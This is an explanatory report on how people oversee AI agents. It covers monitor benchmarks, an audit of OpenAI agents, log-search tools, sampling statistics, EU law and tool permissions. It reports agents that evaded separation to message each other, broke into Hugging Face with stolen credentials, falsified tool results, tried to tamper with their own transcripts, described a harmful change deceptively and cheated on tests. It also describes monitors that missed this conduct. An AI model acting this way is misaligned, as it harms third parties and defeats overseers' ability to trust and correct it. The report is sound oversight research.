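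An automated system could pick the points for the reviewer to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models can do this. Such a model, which the paper calls a *monitor*, reads the record of an agent's work, identifies decisions that the user should verify, and cites the evidence. The paper's benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 software examples.

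*SpecGAP* tests whether a monitor notices choices that the instructions left open. The researchers removed several requirements from a task description but left the finished program unchanged. For example, if the description no longer says how to score unanswered questions, the program still has a rule for scoring them, and the user should know that somebody chose that rule.

*SilentSwap* contains programs that depart from their instructions without failing any of the existing tests. In one, the program should count an answer as correct only if it matches exactly, but it accepts answers with a similar meaning. The researchers made five such changes to each program and confirmed that every change passed the existing tests and failed a new test written to detect it. A reviewer who relied on the message "All tests pass" would miss all 500 changes.

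*FeedbackTrace* uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor receives only the history before the objection and has to find the decision that led to it. The examples are realistic, but they can't include mistakes that no user noticed, and those matter most for this question.

The researchers also developed a way to organise the record for the monitor, the *Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph*. For an agent's run, it works in four steps:

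1. A program divides the record into small pieces of evidence, such as a tool call with its result, and keeps the source of each.
2. It groups the pieces that belong to one activity into a *behaviour*, made up of a demand, an action and a response.
3. It groups related behaviours into *scopes*, and links scopes that have an explicit connection in the record.
4. It presents the scopes to the monitor in order, with the most recent one marked as current and the others as history.

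In one illustration, an agent deletes saved data while cleaning up a session, although the user had asked to keep it. The request and the deletion both look normal when they are far apart in a long log, but a reviewer who reads them side by side can see that they conflict.

The program builds the graph by fixed rules, without a model, so it can't invent evidence as HANSEL's model sometimes did. The monitor can still misinterpret what it reads.

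Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with the original material and then with the organised evidence. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eight, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Set | What the score measures | Original material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | finding the code behind a missing requirement | 0.17–0.50 | 0.36–0.60 |
| SilentSwap | finding the changed lines | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
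| FeedbackTrace | citing at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

All eight models located evidence better with the organised version on all three sets. Their explanations of what a decision meant improved less consistently, and a few became slightly worse. For models, too, finding the relevant part of the record was a different skill from recognising what was wrong there. Even the best models cited no correct evidence in 39 of the 100 real sessions. The researchers ran them with reasoning switched off or set to low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

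Long records made the task harder. For three of the models, the average score on FeedbackTrace with the original material fell from 0.67 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 in the longest third. The median session in the longest third had about 86,000 tokens. With the organised evidence, the average for the longest third was 0.11 higher.

A monitor that flags too much still leaves the user with too much to review. In a separate test, three models had to distinguish 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising from 50 that didn't. With the organised evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with such a decision but also 84% of those without one, while GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%.

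Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sessions contain such a decision. At these rates, GPT-5.6 Luna would flag 845 sessions, of which 47 would be worth checking. GLM-5.3 would flag 179, of which 27 would be worth checking, and it would miss 23 of the 50.

The researchers also connected their method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on documented failures. In one, Codex had to choose the best setting for a classifier, but the plan didn't say whether accuracy or recall (the share of relevant cases the classifier finds) mattered more. Without the added review, Codex decided on its own to favor accuracy, which rose from 70% to 80% while recall fell from 100% to 33%. With the review, it asked the user first.

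Codex raised the main problem in all five tasks with the review and in none without it. It ran each task only once in each condition, and the researchers chose tasks with the kinds of problem the review looks for. The tests scored models and agents rather than people, so they don't show whether a user would check the evidence behind such a warning.

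## How do auditors examine thousands of runs?

An auditor can't read a thousand long logs, so a model usually reads them first and the auditor checks part of its work. The best-documented example is an investigation of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity test in July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

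*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and how the investigators found out. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### What the investigators had to work with

The auditors spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. By the end, they had a copy of the agents' message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each the log of a single agent with its full reasoning.

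The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. They also couldn't question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The private version had over a hundred, so readers of the published report can check less than the investigators could.

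OpenAI and the investigators also agreed on the questions and the dates. The investigation did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder, METR had called for independent researchers to investigate, or at least review, the most serious incidents and to ask how the agents' "motives" arose. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers a longer period than the investigation, and OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* notes that OpenAI's account is less detailed than the investigators'.

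Many of the transcripts contained several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, a person would need about 52 hours to read one and 68,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 of free credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, including the work on the message board.

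### The working procedure

An audit of this kind has four steps:

1. The auditor collects the logs and checks whether any are missing.
2. The auditor searches them for known words and groups similar runs or messages, to learn what there is to ask about.
3. A model reads every log with a written question and flags the passages that answer it.
4. The auditor reads the flagged passages in context, and some randomly chosen logs that the model didn't flag.

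The question in the third step needs more care than it may seem to. Suppose a company wants to know whether its office agents delete files that users wanted to keep. The instructions to the model might be:

```
Question      Did the agent delete a file that the user had asked
              it to keep?
Include       deletions by a script that the agent ran
Leave out     temporary files that the agent created itself
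Answer with   yes, no or unclear, plus the step numbers of the
              user's request and of the deletion
```

In the `tidy.sh` example, the user might have asked the agent at step 30 to leave the `reports` folder alone. A useful answer would cite that request, the change of folder at step 47 and the script's run at step 80, which the auditor could check in minutes. If the answer were only "yes", the auditor would have to search the whole log.

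Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result a lot. Wijk and colleagues asked how many agents had shown an interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Their final figure was at least 20%, but earlier, looser criteria that also covered some related behaviour gave around 50%. They think the model interpreted the final question too narrowly.

The same difficulty affects tests of what models can do. When METR (2026) measured how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task prohibits as cheating, and it detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Someone has to find those runs in the logs and decide whether to count them as successes or failures before METR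 can publish a score.

### Tools for searching logs

Auditors can buy or download software for the middle steps. Docent, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, lets a user ask a question in ordinary language about a collection of runs. A model searches each run for matches, and Docent links the answers to the passages that support them. Docent can also group the matches, so an auditor who asks where agents went wrong gets a handful of recurring problems instead of hundreds of separate comments.

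Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for testing models, stores each run in a log file and has a viewer that displays the messages and tool calls in order. A companion tool, Inspect Scout, runs *scanners* over many transcripts at once. A scanner can search for a text pattern, such as the name of a deletion tool, or ask a model a question about each transcript. The auditor can compare a scanner's answers with labels that people assigned to a few transcripts, and reword the question if the answers don't match the labels.

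Searching for a text pattern takes little compute and finds every exact match, but it would miss the settings change in the `tidy.sh` run. A model might connect the steps, but it might also miss the connection or report one that doesn't exist.

### Finding out what is missing

Someone has usually selected the logs an auditor receives. On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could find only agents that left signs OpenAI already knew about.

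To test how complete the set of transcripts was, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

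Three out of fifteen is a rough measurement, compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but it showed that most of the activity was probably missing. OpenAI had earlier declined to assemble a broader set of transcripts because of the time it would take. It now invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for the message board's name. When the investigators repeated the test, the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the sampled messages.

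Even then, most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing to work out which agent had acted first. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

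At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that the agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler falsifications and found none, but a successful one might leave no trace in the transcript. An auditor who suspects this needs a second record that the agent can't access, such as one kept by the service that received the call.

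### What the model got wrong

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as a team of agents, often with several layers of sub-agents, to look for patterns and pick out passages for review. The investigators mainly read these passages and related messages. For some episodes in their report, they couldn't read enough of the transcript to verify the model's account.

Checking the model's work also required a lot of reading, because it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 400 words a page, reading it all once would take 28 hours, and the most important findings were often hard to spot. The analysis was hard to check against the agents' messages too, because many of the messages were long strings of capitals and abbreviations that meant little without their context.

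Some errors went unnoticed for a while. The model left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its count of 96 falsified transcripts was too low because it missed several cases that the investigators knew about from elsewhere, including that of the agent that had started the message board.

The errors of judgement are more worrying, because a reader can't find them by checking a number. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as a routine diagnostic. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this description was deceptive. The investigators asked for a second review, and the second reviewer suggested that the first may have overstated the problem,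 partly because the other agents had approved the change.

Wijk told The Indian Express that the model's main fault was that it was "very credulous". Agents tend to give reasons for what they do, so an auditor's assistant that accepts those reasons will find most runs acceptable. A second reading by the same model doesn't help much, since both readings can have the same bias.

The investigators improved the results somewhat by changing their instructions. They still think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they call a manual investigation of this size "completely infeasible" in the days available.

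The investigators also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, had lied to them in its analysis. They noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have detected one. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks that will probably change. Using another developer's model for part of the work would be an obvious precaution, although two models can make the same unintentional mistake.

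These doubts affect some of the report's claims more than others. Anyone with access to the files can recount the messages. The share of agents that did a certain thing depends on classifications by a model that is known to have missed some cases. Claims about why the agents acted as they did are the weakest, because they rest on passages that the model chose and often interpreted.

### How well models find errors in logs

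The investigation can't provide an error rate because it had no logs in which people had already marked the errors. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) built an early test with marked errors from 148 logs of agents that searched for information or fixed software. Four people with experience in software and debugging marked 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per log.

A model that takes the test receives the whole log and has to list each error, with its location and its type. There are types for invented facts, ignored instructions, badly chosen tools and so on. *Joint accuracy* measures whether the model gets both the location and the type right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google, had the best results:

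| | Information searches | Software fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Average log length in tokens | 287,000 | 617,000 |
| Location accuracy | 55% | 24% |
| Joint accuracy | 18% | 5% |

The combined joint accuracy was 11%. Three of the eight models couldn't take the software test because the logs didn't fit in their context windows. Scores were lower on longer logs, although length explained only part of the variation. Deshpande and colleagues tested one model at three reasoning settings, and it did slightly better with more reasoning.

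An auditor mostly needs an error's location and can decide on its type afterwards, so the 55% is the more relevant figure for the information searches. About 42% of the marked errors concerned formatting or instructions that the agent hadn't followed, and some were trivial, such as printing the first 20 characters of a list instead of the first 20 lines. The results therefore don't show that a model misses 89% of serious problems.

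The models were especially bad at finding *context handling failures*, in which the agent loses track of earlier information or instructions. Nearly all the models scored zero on these failures, which matter to reviewers. To find one, a reader has to compare two distant parts of the log, as with `tidy.sh`.

The answer key may also be missing some errors. The annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes on each log, which is enough time to read about 8,000 words at an average speed. The average log of an information search has about 215,000 words. Much of a raw log is repeated text that an expert can skip, and the annotators agreed well with each other on a separate set of 63 logs. But people who skim in the same way tend to miss the same errors, and a model that found one of those errors would lose marks for it.

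The models in this test date from the spring of 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The newer models that Sun and colleagues tested also did worse on longer logs, but AgentMonBench has different tasks, so comparing the scores wouldn't measure progress. In both tests, the better models were useful for suggesting where to look but too unreliable to show that a log contained no problem.

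### What a random sample can show

Since a model misses some problems, an auditor also has to read logs that the model didn't flag. Suppose the auditor reads 300 logs chosen at random from 100,000 and finds nothing wrong. How many of the 100,000 could still contain a problem?

If a share p of all logs has a problem, the chance that one random log has none is 1 − p, and the chance that all 300 have none is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

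```
(1 − p)^300  =  0.05
p            =  1 − 0.05^(1/300)  =  0.0099, or about 1%
```

So if auditors find no bad logs in a sample of 300, a full set of 100,000 could still contain up to about 1,000. For samples of this size, dividing 3 by the number of logs sampled gives nearly the same upper limit on the share of bad logs.

The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every problem in the logs they read. If they notice only a share s, then p × s takes the place of p, and the bound becomes approximately

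```
p  =  3 / (number of logs × s)
```

If s is one half, the bound doubles to 2%, or 2,000 logs. One half is realistic because it is close to what participants achieved in the last of the Microsoft studies, where they knew they were looking for errors.

The next table uses 35 minutes per log, the middle of the range for the annotators of TRAIL.

| Logs read, no problem found | Reading time | Upper bound if the reader notices all problems | Upper bound if the reader notices half |
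|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 hours | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 175 hours | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 1,750 hours | 0.1% | 0.2% |

An auditor reading full-time would need a month to reach the second row of the table and most of a year to reach the third. An auditor who gets tired will also notice less towards the end, so the later logs add less than the table implies.

Random samples work well for studying common behaviour but are nearly useless for finding rare disasters. Wijk and colleagues took 30 random agents and found that 9 had received tasks that originated with one coordinating agent. That result is compatible with a true share between about 15% and 49%, which is imprecise but enough to show that the coordinator mattered. But if 10 logs in 100,000 show an agent destroying a company's data, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including any of them.

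Flagging works better for rare events, and the auditor can then use the random sample to estimate how many problems the model missed. Suppose the model flags 1,000 of the 100,000 logs and the auditor confirms 200 real problems. The auditor then reads 300 of the 99,000 unflagged logs and finds nothing. Even if the auditor overlooked nothing in those 300, up to about 980 problems could remain among the unflagged logs. The model may have found nearly all the problems, or as few as 200 out of 1,180 (17%). Auditors who report the 200 problems without estimating how many were missed give readers little idea of the total.

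### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and human oversight for *high-risk* systems, a category that depends on what people use a system for. It includes systems for selecting job applicants, assessing people's credit, grading students and several kinds of police work, as well as safety components of products such as machines and medical devices. An agent that writes software or tidies a folder isn't normally high-risk, but the same agent probably is if a company uses it to rank job applicants.

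Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The records must make it possible to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For all other systems, developers must decide which events are relevant. Other articles require developers and the organisations that use their systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which may be too short if a problem is discovered a year later.

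Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the Act's term for overreliance. How far these measures go depends on the system's risk and autonomy.

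These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 12 doesn't require logs that a person can read in a reasonable time. A file with a million tokens of JSON per run could satisfy it if the file recorded the relevant events. The Act's closest provision is Article 13, which requires the instructions for a high-risk system to explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs. Article 14 could support a stronger requirement, because people can hardly oversee a system effectively through a record they can't follow. But it covers oversight while the system is in use, not an audit months later.

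## How can users choose which tools an agent has?

An agent can't call a tool that its harness doesn't offer to the model. Turning off unneeded tools before a task therefore prevents some harmful calls, and it also makes each request shorter. Most harnesses have switches for this, but the switches differ in how precise they are and how long a choice lasts.

### Switches for servers and single tools

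VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, lists an agent's tools on a settings page. The user can turn off single tools or a whole group, such as every tool from one extension. VS Code's *Use tools with agents* warns that the choice persists across windows and can affect other sessions. If a user turns on a deletion tool for one task, it stays available for the next.

VS Code's earlier tool picker let users choose tools separately for each request, according to VS Code's *Use tools in chat*. The picker is now available only in an older harness called Local, which VS Code will remove in February 2027.

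VS Code also separates turning a tool on from approving its calls. For the `delete_file` tool from the first example, the possible settings are:

```
off                     the model can't choose delete_file
on, not approved        the model can call it, and the user sees a prompt
on, approved            the model can call it, and it runs at once
```

In Cursor, users can turn off whole servers, which then don't load, according to Cursor's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. They can also turn off single tools by clicking them in a list, which keeps those tools out of the context, according to a reply in the forum thread *MCP Servers Enabled via Context*. Cursor's "tool allowlists" for company administrators instead determine which tools run automatically, and an empty list for a server allows all of its tools.

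In Claude, users can turn each connected service, or *connector*, on or off for a single conversation. According to Anthropic's help page, owners of business accounts can also set a single tool or a category of tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for everyone. It is unclear from the page whether a blocked tool's definition is still included in the request, so blocking a tool may prevent calls without making the request shorter.

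Individual users have similar settings. Rentman, a software company with its own connector, tells users that changes take effect in the next conversation, so blocking a tool may not stop an agent already working. Hartherz, in *Claude*, a guide to read-only connectors, points out that auto mode treats "Needs approval" as permission, so a user who wants to be certain a tool won't run has to block it.

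Claude's "Tool access" setting only controls when tool definitions load. Anthropic's *Manage Claude’s tool access* (2026) lists three modes: "Auto", which is the default, "Always available" and "On demand". In all three, Claude can still use any connector that is on.

### Groups and read-only modes

Server authors can sort their tools into named groups so users don't have to go through them one by one. GitHub (2026) lists 20 groups for version 1.4.0 of its MCP server, such as `issues`, `pull_requests` and `secret_protection`. The server offers five of them by default. GitHub's separate guide to configuring the groups lists only three defaults, so a user who relied on it might not expect the other two.

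Users can combine groups with single tools. GitHub (2025) gives the example of enabling the whole group for pull requests and adding one tool from the group for issues. The following command does something similar, with a limit on top:

```
github-mcp-server --toolsets issues --tools get_file_contents --read-only
```

The server now offers the tools that read issues and one tool that reads files. If the user had also named a tool that creates pull requests, read-only mode would have excluded it. A misspelled tool name stops the server from starting, so the user finds out at once.

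Read-only mode relies on the tools' annotations. According to Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode*, the server's code leaves out any tool that its author didn't mark as read-only. A write tool would therefore stay available only if its author wrongly marked it as read-only. The monitoring company Grafana Labs describes a similar switch, which disables all write operations, in *Enable and disable tools*.

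Merging tools saves text but makes the switches less precise. In January, GitHub (2026) consolidated its tools for planning boards and saved around 23,000 tokens, or 50%. In another part of the server, the tool `actions_run_trigger` has a `method` argument. One method starts an automated workflow, and others act on an existing run. A user who needs one of these methods has to enable them all.

Sometimes the model can also turn tools on and off. According to CoplayDev's *Tool Groups*, an MCP server for the game engine Unity starts with a core group of tools, and the model can activate others by calling `manage_tools`. This keeps requests short, but the list of tools may change after the user reads it.

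### Limits on the number of tools

Some harnesses have limited how many tools an agent can have. Several of these limits are gone or soon will be, so older advice about them is often wrong.

| Harness | Limit | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code, Local | 128 tools per request | in force until VS Code removes Local |
| VS Code, Copilot | none documented | current harness |
| Cursor | formerly 40 tools | none documented |
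| Google's Antigravity | 100 tools per server | based on a user's report |

Cursor limited the number of tools to help the model choose among them, according to a reply in the forum thread *Increase the MCP tool*. In *MCP Server 40-Tool Limit in Cursor*, a user with 50 tools quoted the warning that "some tools may not be available to the agent". The warning didn't name them, so the user couldn't tell which tools the agent had. Cursor dropped the limit when it began loading tool definitions as needed, according to a reply in *Regarding the quantity limit of MCP tools*. The Antigravity figure comes from *Antigravity IDE Hardcoded MCP Tool Limit (100)*, a complaint on Google's developer forum.

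Limiting the number of tools an agent has does little to make it safer. An agent with 39 search tools and one tool that can run any command is more dangerous than an agent with 80 search tools.

### Displays of the definitions

To choose well, the user has to see what the tools are. The most complete display is for developers. WebMCP is a way for a website to offer tools to an agent in the browser, and Chrome has a panel for inspecting them. Chrome for Developers' *Debug WebMCP tools* describes two lists:

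- *Available tools* has each tool's name and description as the agent receives them, with a count of how often the agent has called it.
- *Invoked tools* has every call in order, with its status, its exact input and its output or error message.

The developer can also fill in arguments and run a tool by hand, which is the quickest way to find out whether "Deletes" means moving a file to the recycle bin or erasing it permanently. The test is a real call, so it needs a disposable file.

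A count of zero shows that the agent didn't call a tool, but not whether the agent considered it, which is what Chrome suggests using the counter to check. A tool whose count is still zero after many similar tasks is a good candidate for the user to turn off.

Cursor's command-line version can print the names, descriptions and parameters of a server's tools, according to Cursor's *MCP*. But most users who read the whole list would probably still not learn which tools are risky. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found that 65% of their descriptions stated only a basic function and only 7% included any security information.

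### Choosing eight tools out of 120

Suppose a user has five servers and wants the agent to collect this week's bug reports, find the code changes that fixed them, and post a summary in the team's chat. The numbers here are invented:

| Server | Tools | Needed for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Code host | 45 | 3 |
| Issue tracker | 30 | 3 |
| Team chat | 15 | 2 |
| Documents | 20 | 0 |
| Database | 10 | 0 |
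| Total | 120 | 8 |

At 200 tokens each, close to Atlassian's count for GitHub, the 120 definitions contain about 18,000 words and take 76 minutes to read. A sensible user would instead read each tool's name and about 15 words of its description, which takes just under 8 minutes in total, and then spend another 5 minutes reading the eight chosen definitions in full.

Some of the right eight tools aren't obvious. Posting a message may require the channel's ID, which a different tool looks up. A user who turned on only the posting tool would find this out when the call failed. *AT-AT* (2026), a system that rewrites tool descriptions based on records of past runs, added guidance about this dependency to chat tools, so models evidently overlook it too.

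The benefit depends on the switches available. The third row assumes that the relevant groups contain 35 tools.

| Switches | Tools left | Tokens of definitions per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 24,000 |
| Two servers off | 90 | 18,000 |
| Two servers off, relevant groups only | 35 | 7,000 |
| Single tools | 8 | 1,600 |

Choosing individual tools removes 22,400 tokens of tool definitions from every request, or 2.24 million over 100 steps. It doesn't shorten the history, which would reach 150,000 tokens by step 100 in the earlier example. The saving is smaller with deferred loading, which already leaves out most of the definitions, but turning the tools off also prevents the agent from finding them.

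Limiting an agent's tools mainly helps a reviewer by reducing the number of things that can go wrong. If none of the eight tools can delete an issue, the reviewer doesn't have to look for deletions through these servers. An auditor can later rule out actions in the same way if the log includes the tool definitions for each step.

Thirteen minutes of preparation is hard to justify for a task that takes the agent five minutes, but makes more sense for one that the user repeats every week. VS Code lets users save a selection of tools as part of a custom agent, according to VS Code's *Understand tools in AI agents*.

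A user's choice of tools may not last. Future AGI's *Choose connector tools* warns that its product turns all of a server's tools back on each time it fetches the list of them, which can happen when the user signs in again. A Cursor user reported the same problem in *MCP Tools Being Re-enabled* and suspected that switching projects, restarting or upgrading caused it.

### Editing a description

Some products let administrators rewrite a tool's description instead of removing the tool. In the AI platform Bike4Mind, a table marks each tool as "Code" if it has its original definition and "DB" if an administrator has changed it. According to Bike4Mind's *Tool Definitions*, each tool has a short description that appears on screen and a full one of up to 10,000 characters, with sections on when and when not to use the tool. A person who reads only the short description can therefore miss instructions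 in the full one.

Each edit creates a numbered version. Administrators can restore the original, but this permanently deletes the edited text. An auditor who wants to know what the model read last month would need a copy from somewhere else, such as the stored requests.

GitHub's server keeps edits in a separate file, and the administrator can export the current descriptions. An edit to `delete_file` might look like this:

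```
original   Deletes one file from the project folder.
edited     Deletes one file from the project folder.
           Use only for files in "temp".
```

The new sentence may make the model more careful, but it doesn't change the tool's code. If the model calls the tool on a file in `reports`, the tool still deletes it. A reviewer who reads the edited description could wrongly think that the tool works only in `temp`.

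An administrator's edits to a tool's description can also go out of date, because they are separate from the code and may still describe an old version after an update. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers update descriptions together with the code.

Changing other parts of a definition is riskier. If an administrator renames the `path` parameter and the code still expects `path`, every call fails. A new tool name can break permission rules that refer to the old one. The edits that *AT-AT* accepted in its tests on company tools did not change names or parameters, so they avoided both problems.

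### Definitions that change after approval

Even a careful choice of tools can become outdated because a server's author can change a tool after the user approves it. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In one release, its `execute_command` tool took a command and a time limit. The next release added a `shell` argument, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets the command. A rule the user wrote for one interpreter may not be safe for another.

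Users may not find out when a tool they approved changes. On 30 September 2026, Ameur and colleagues checked how eight products react when an approved tool gains new arguments. Six didn't ask for approval again, and they couldn't determine what the other two, Cursor and Claude Desktop, do. VS Code ties approvals to a tool's name, and Claude Code's documentation describes permission rules that also match names. The harness doesn't have to tell the user about a change, even if the server announces it.

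According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the public registry of MCP servers doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so nobody can detect a changed definition from its data. The paper recommends that the registry store each version and publish the differences in a form that harnesses can read.

A harness could then show the user only what is new. For an invented update to `delete_file`, the display might be:

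```
  delete_file
    path        file to delete
+   permanent   true = skip the recycle bin
```

This takes seconds to read, and the user can approve the new version or refuse it. Deciding how often to ask is harder. With *pinning*, the harness stores the approved definition, or a fingerprint of it, and asks the user again after any change. *ETDI* (2025), an early proposal of this kind, also has the server's author sign each version.

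Ameur and colleagues propose asking the user only when a change to a tool could let the agent do something new. Their program compares the tool's old and new parameter schemas. If the old schema already accepted every value that the new one accepts, the approval carries over. If the new schema accepts any other values, or the program can't determine this, it suspends the tool and asks the user.

The comparison of the rules covers 604 releases of 39 servers from January 2025 to September 2026. The last column is a rough conversion to one user with five average servers.

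| When the harness asks again | Questions in total | Per month with five servers |
|---|---|---|
| After any change to the definition | 2,004 | 12 |
| After any change to the parameters | 1,197 | 7 |
| If the change could allow something new | 645 | 4 |
| If old calls might stop working | 617 | 4 |

The last two rules prompt the user about equally often, but for different changes. The check software developers usually use, whether old calls still work, would have silently accepted 412 changes that gave the agent more freedom, including the one to Desktop Commander. By the researchers' count, at least 76 of these affected something important, such as where data goes or how a command runs.

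Ameur and colleagues worry that users would still rubber-stamp 645 questions. Those questions are spread over 39 servers and 21 months, which makes them far less frequent than the permission prompts a developer may see in a day. Some users would face more questions, however, because the numbers vary widely around the average and the study sampled at most 20 releases per server. New tools would add five or six questions a month under every rule. Grouping similar questions would help, since one server added the same two arguments to 37 tools in a single update.

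In Anthropic's platform for building agents, tools from MCP servers require approval by default, so a tool that appears after an update can't run unnoticed. A developer who chooses automatic approval for a server removes this protection.

None of these rules detects a change to a tool's code if the definition stays the same. For example, `delete_file` could start erasing files permanently, and the harness would have no difference to show. A server's author can also write a description that deliberately misleads the model, and a user who approves the tool based on that description has little protection.

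### What removing a tool achieves

Most coding agents have a tool that runs any command, and it can often replace a tool that the user has removed:

```
removed          delete_file    path: budget_2024.csv
still possible   run_command    rm budget_2024.csv
```

If the agent can do the same thing with a command, removing a tool gains the user nothing and makes the log harder to search. Removing the command tool as well would prevent this, but then a coding agent couldn't run tests. For online services, the result depends on where the login details are. If only the MCP server has them, turning off the server's deletion tool prevents deletions by this route. If the user is also logged in to the service on their computer, the agent may still be able to delete things with a command.

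Limiting the login itself is more reliable. GitHub lets users create access tokens (a kind of password for programs) with restricted permissions, and for some of these tokens, its server hides the tools they can't use. If a token doesn't have permission to delete repositories, an agent can't use it to delete them by any method.

Removing powerful tools is still worthwhile because it prevents agents from using them unnecessarily. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents in simulations sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one was enough, or switched to it after a temporary failure. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) investigates a gentler remedy, telling the model how powerful each tool is.

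Users also have to predict which tools a task needs. If they remove too many, the agent may stop halfway or use the command tool instead, whose calls are harder to review. Someone who has never done the task can't easily tell which eight of 120 tools it requires, and such people may be the most likely to delegate it.

No user study appears to have tested whether switching off tools helps people oversee an agent. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* provides the closest evidence, as it also tested rules that people set in advance. Thirty-five participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They then supervised the same simulated day as the group that approved each action separately.

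The participants with rules stopped 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the other group. The rules themselves rarely caused the failures. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some of these participants after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

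Turning off a tool is most like choosing "never". Participants chose "never" for only 16 rules, but those rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to notice them.

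## How can users edit a plan or a tool call before it runs?

A user who sets a tool to "ask" usually gets a prompt with two options, allow or refuse. If the agent has chosen the right tool but the wrong file, neither option is quite what the user wants. Some harnesses therefore let the user edit the call, and others let the user edit the plan, the history or the agent's memory.

### Correcting one call

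LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers a component that pauses certain tool calls until a person decides what to do. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes four decisions, and the developer chooses which ones to allow for each tool:

- *Approve* runs the call as the model proposed it.
- *Edit* changes the call and then runs it.
- *Reject* stops the call and sends the person's feedback to the model.
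- *Respond* returns the person's own words as the tool's result. It is for tools whose purpose is to ask the user a question.

According to LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*, an edit can replace the tool as well as the arguments. An invented example:

```
proposed   delete_file   path: budget_2024.csv
edited     move_file     from: budget_2024.csv   to: archive/
```

The user gets the safer action immediately, but the model based its approach on the original call. LangChain warns that after a large edit, the model may rethink its approach and run the tool several times or do something unexpected. Here it might find the file in `archive` and try to delete it again. In one of its two modes, LangChain adds a note by default to inform the model that a person replaced the call.

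Choosing the wrong type of decision can also cause errors. If the user types "No, keep it" as a *respond* decision, the model receives those words as the result of a successful call and may continue as if the file had been deleted.

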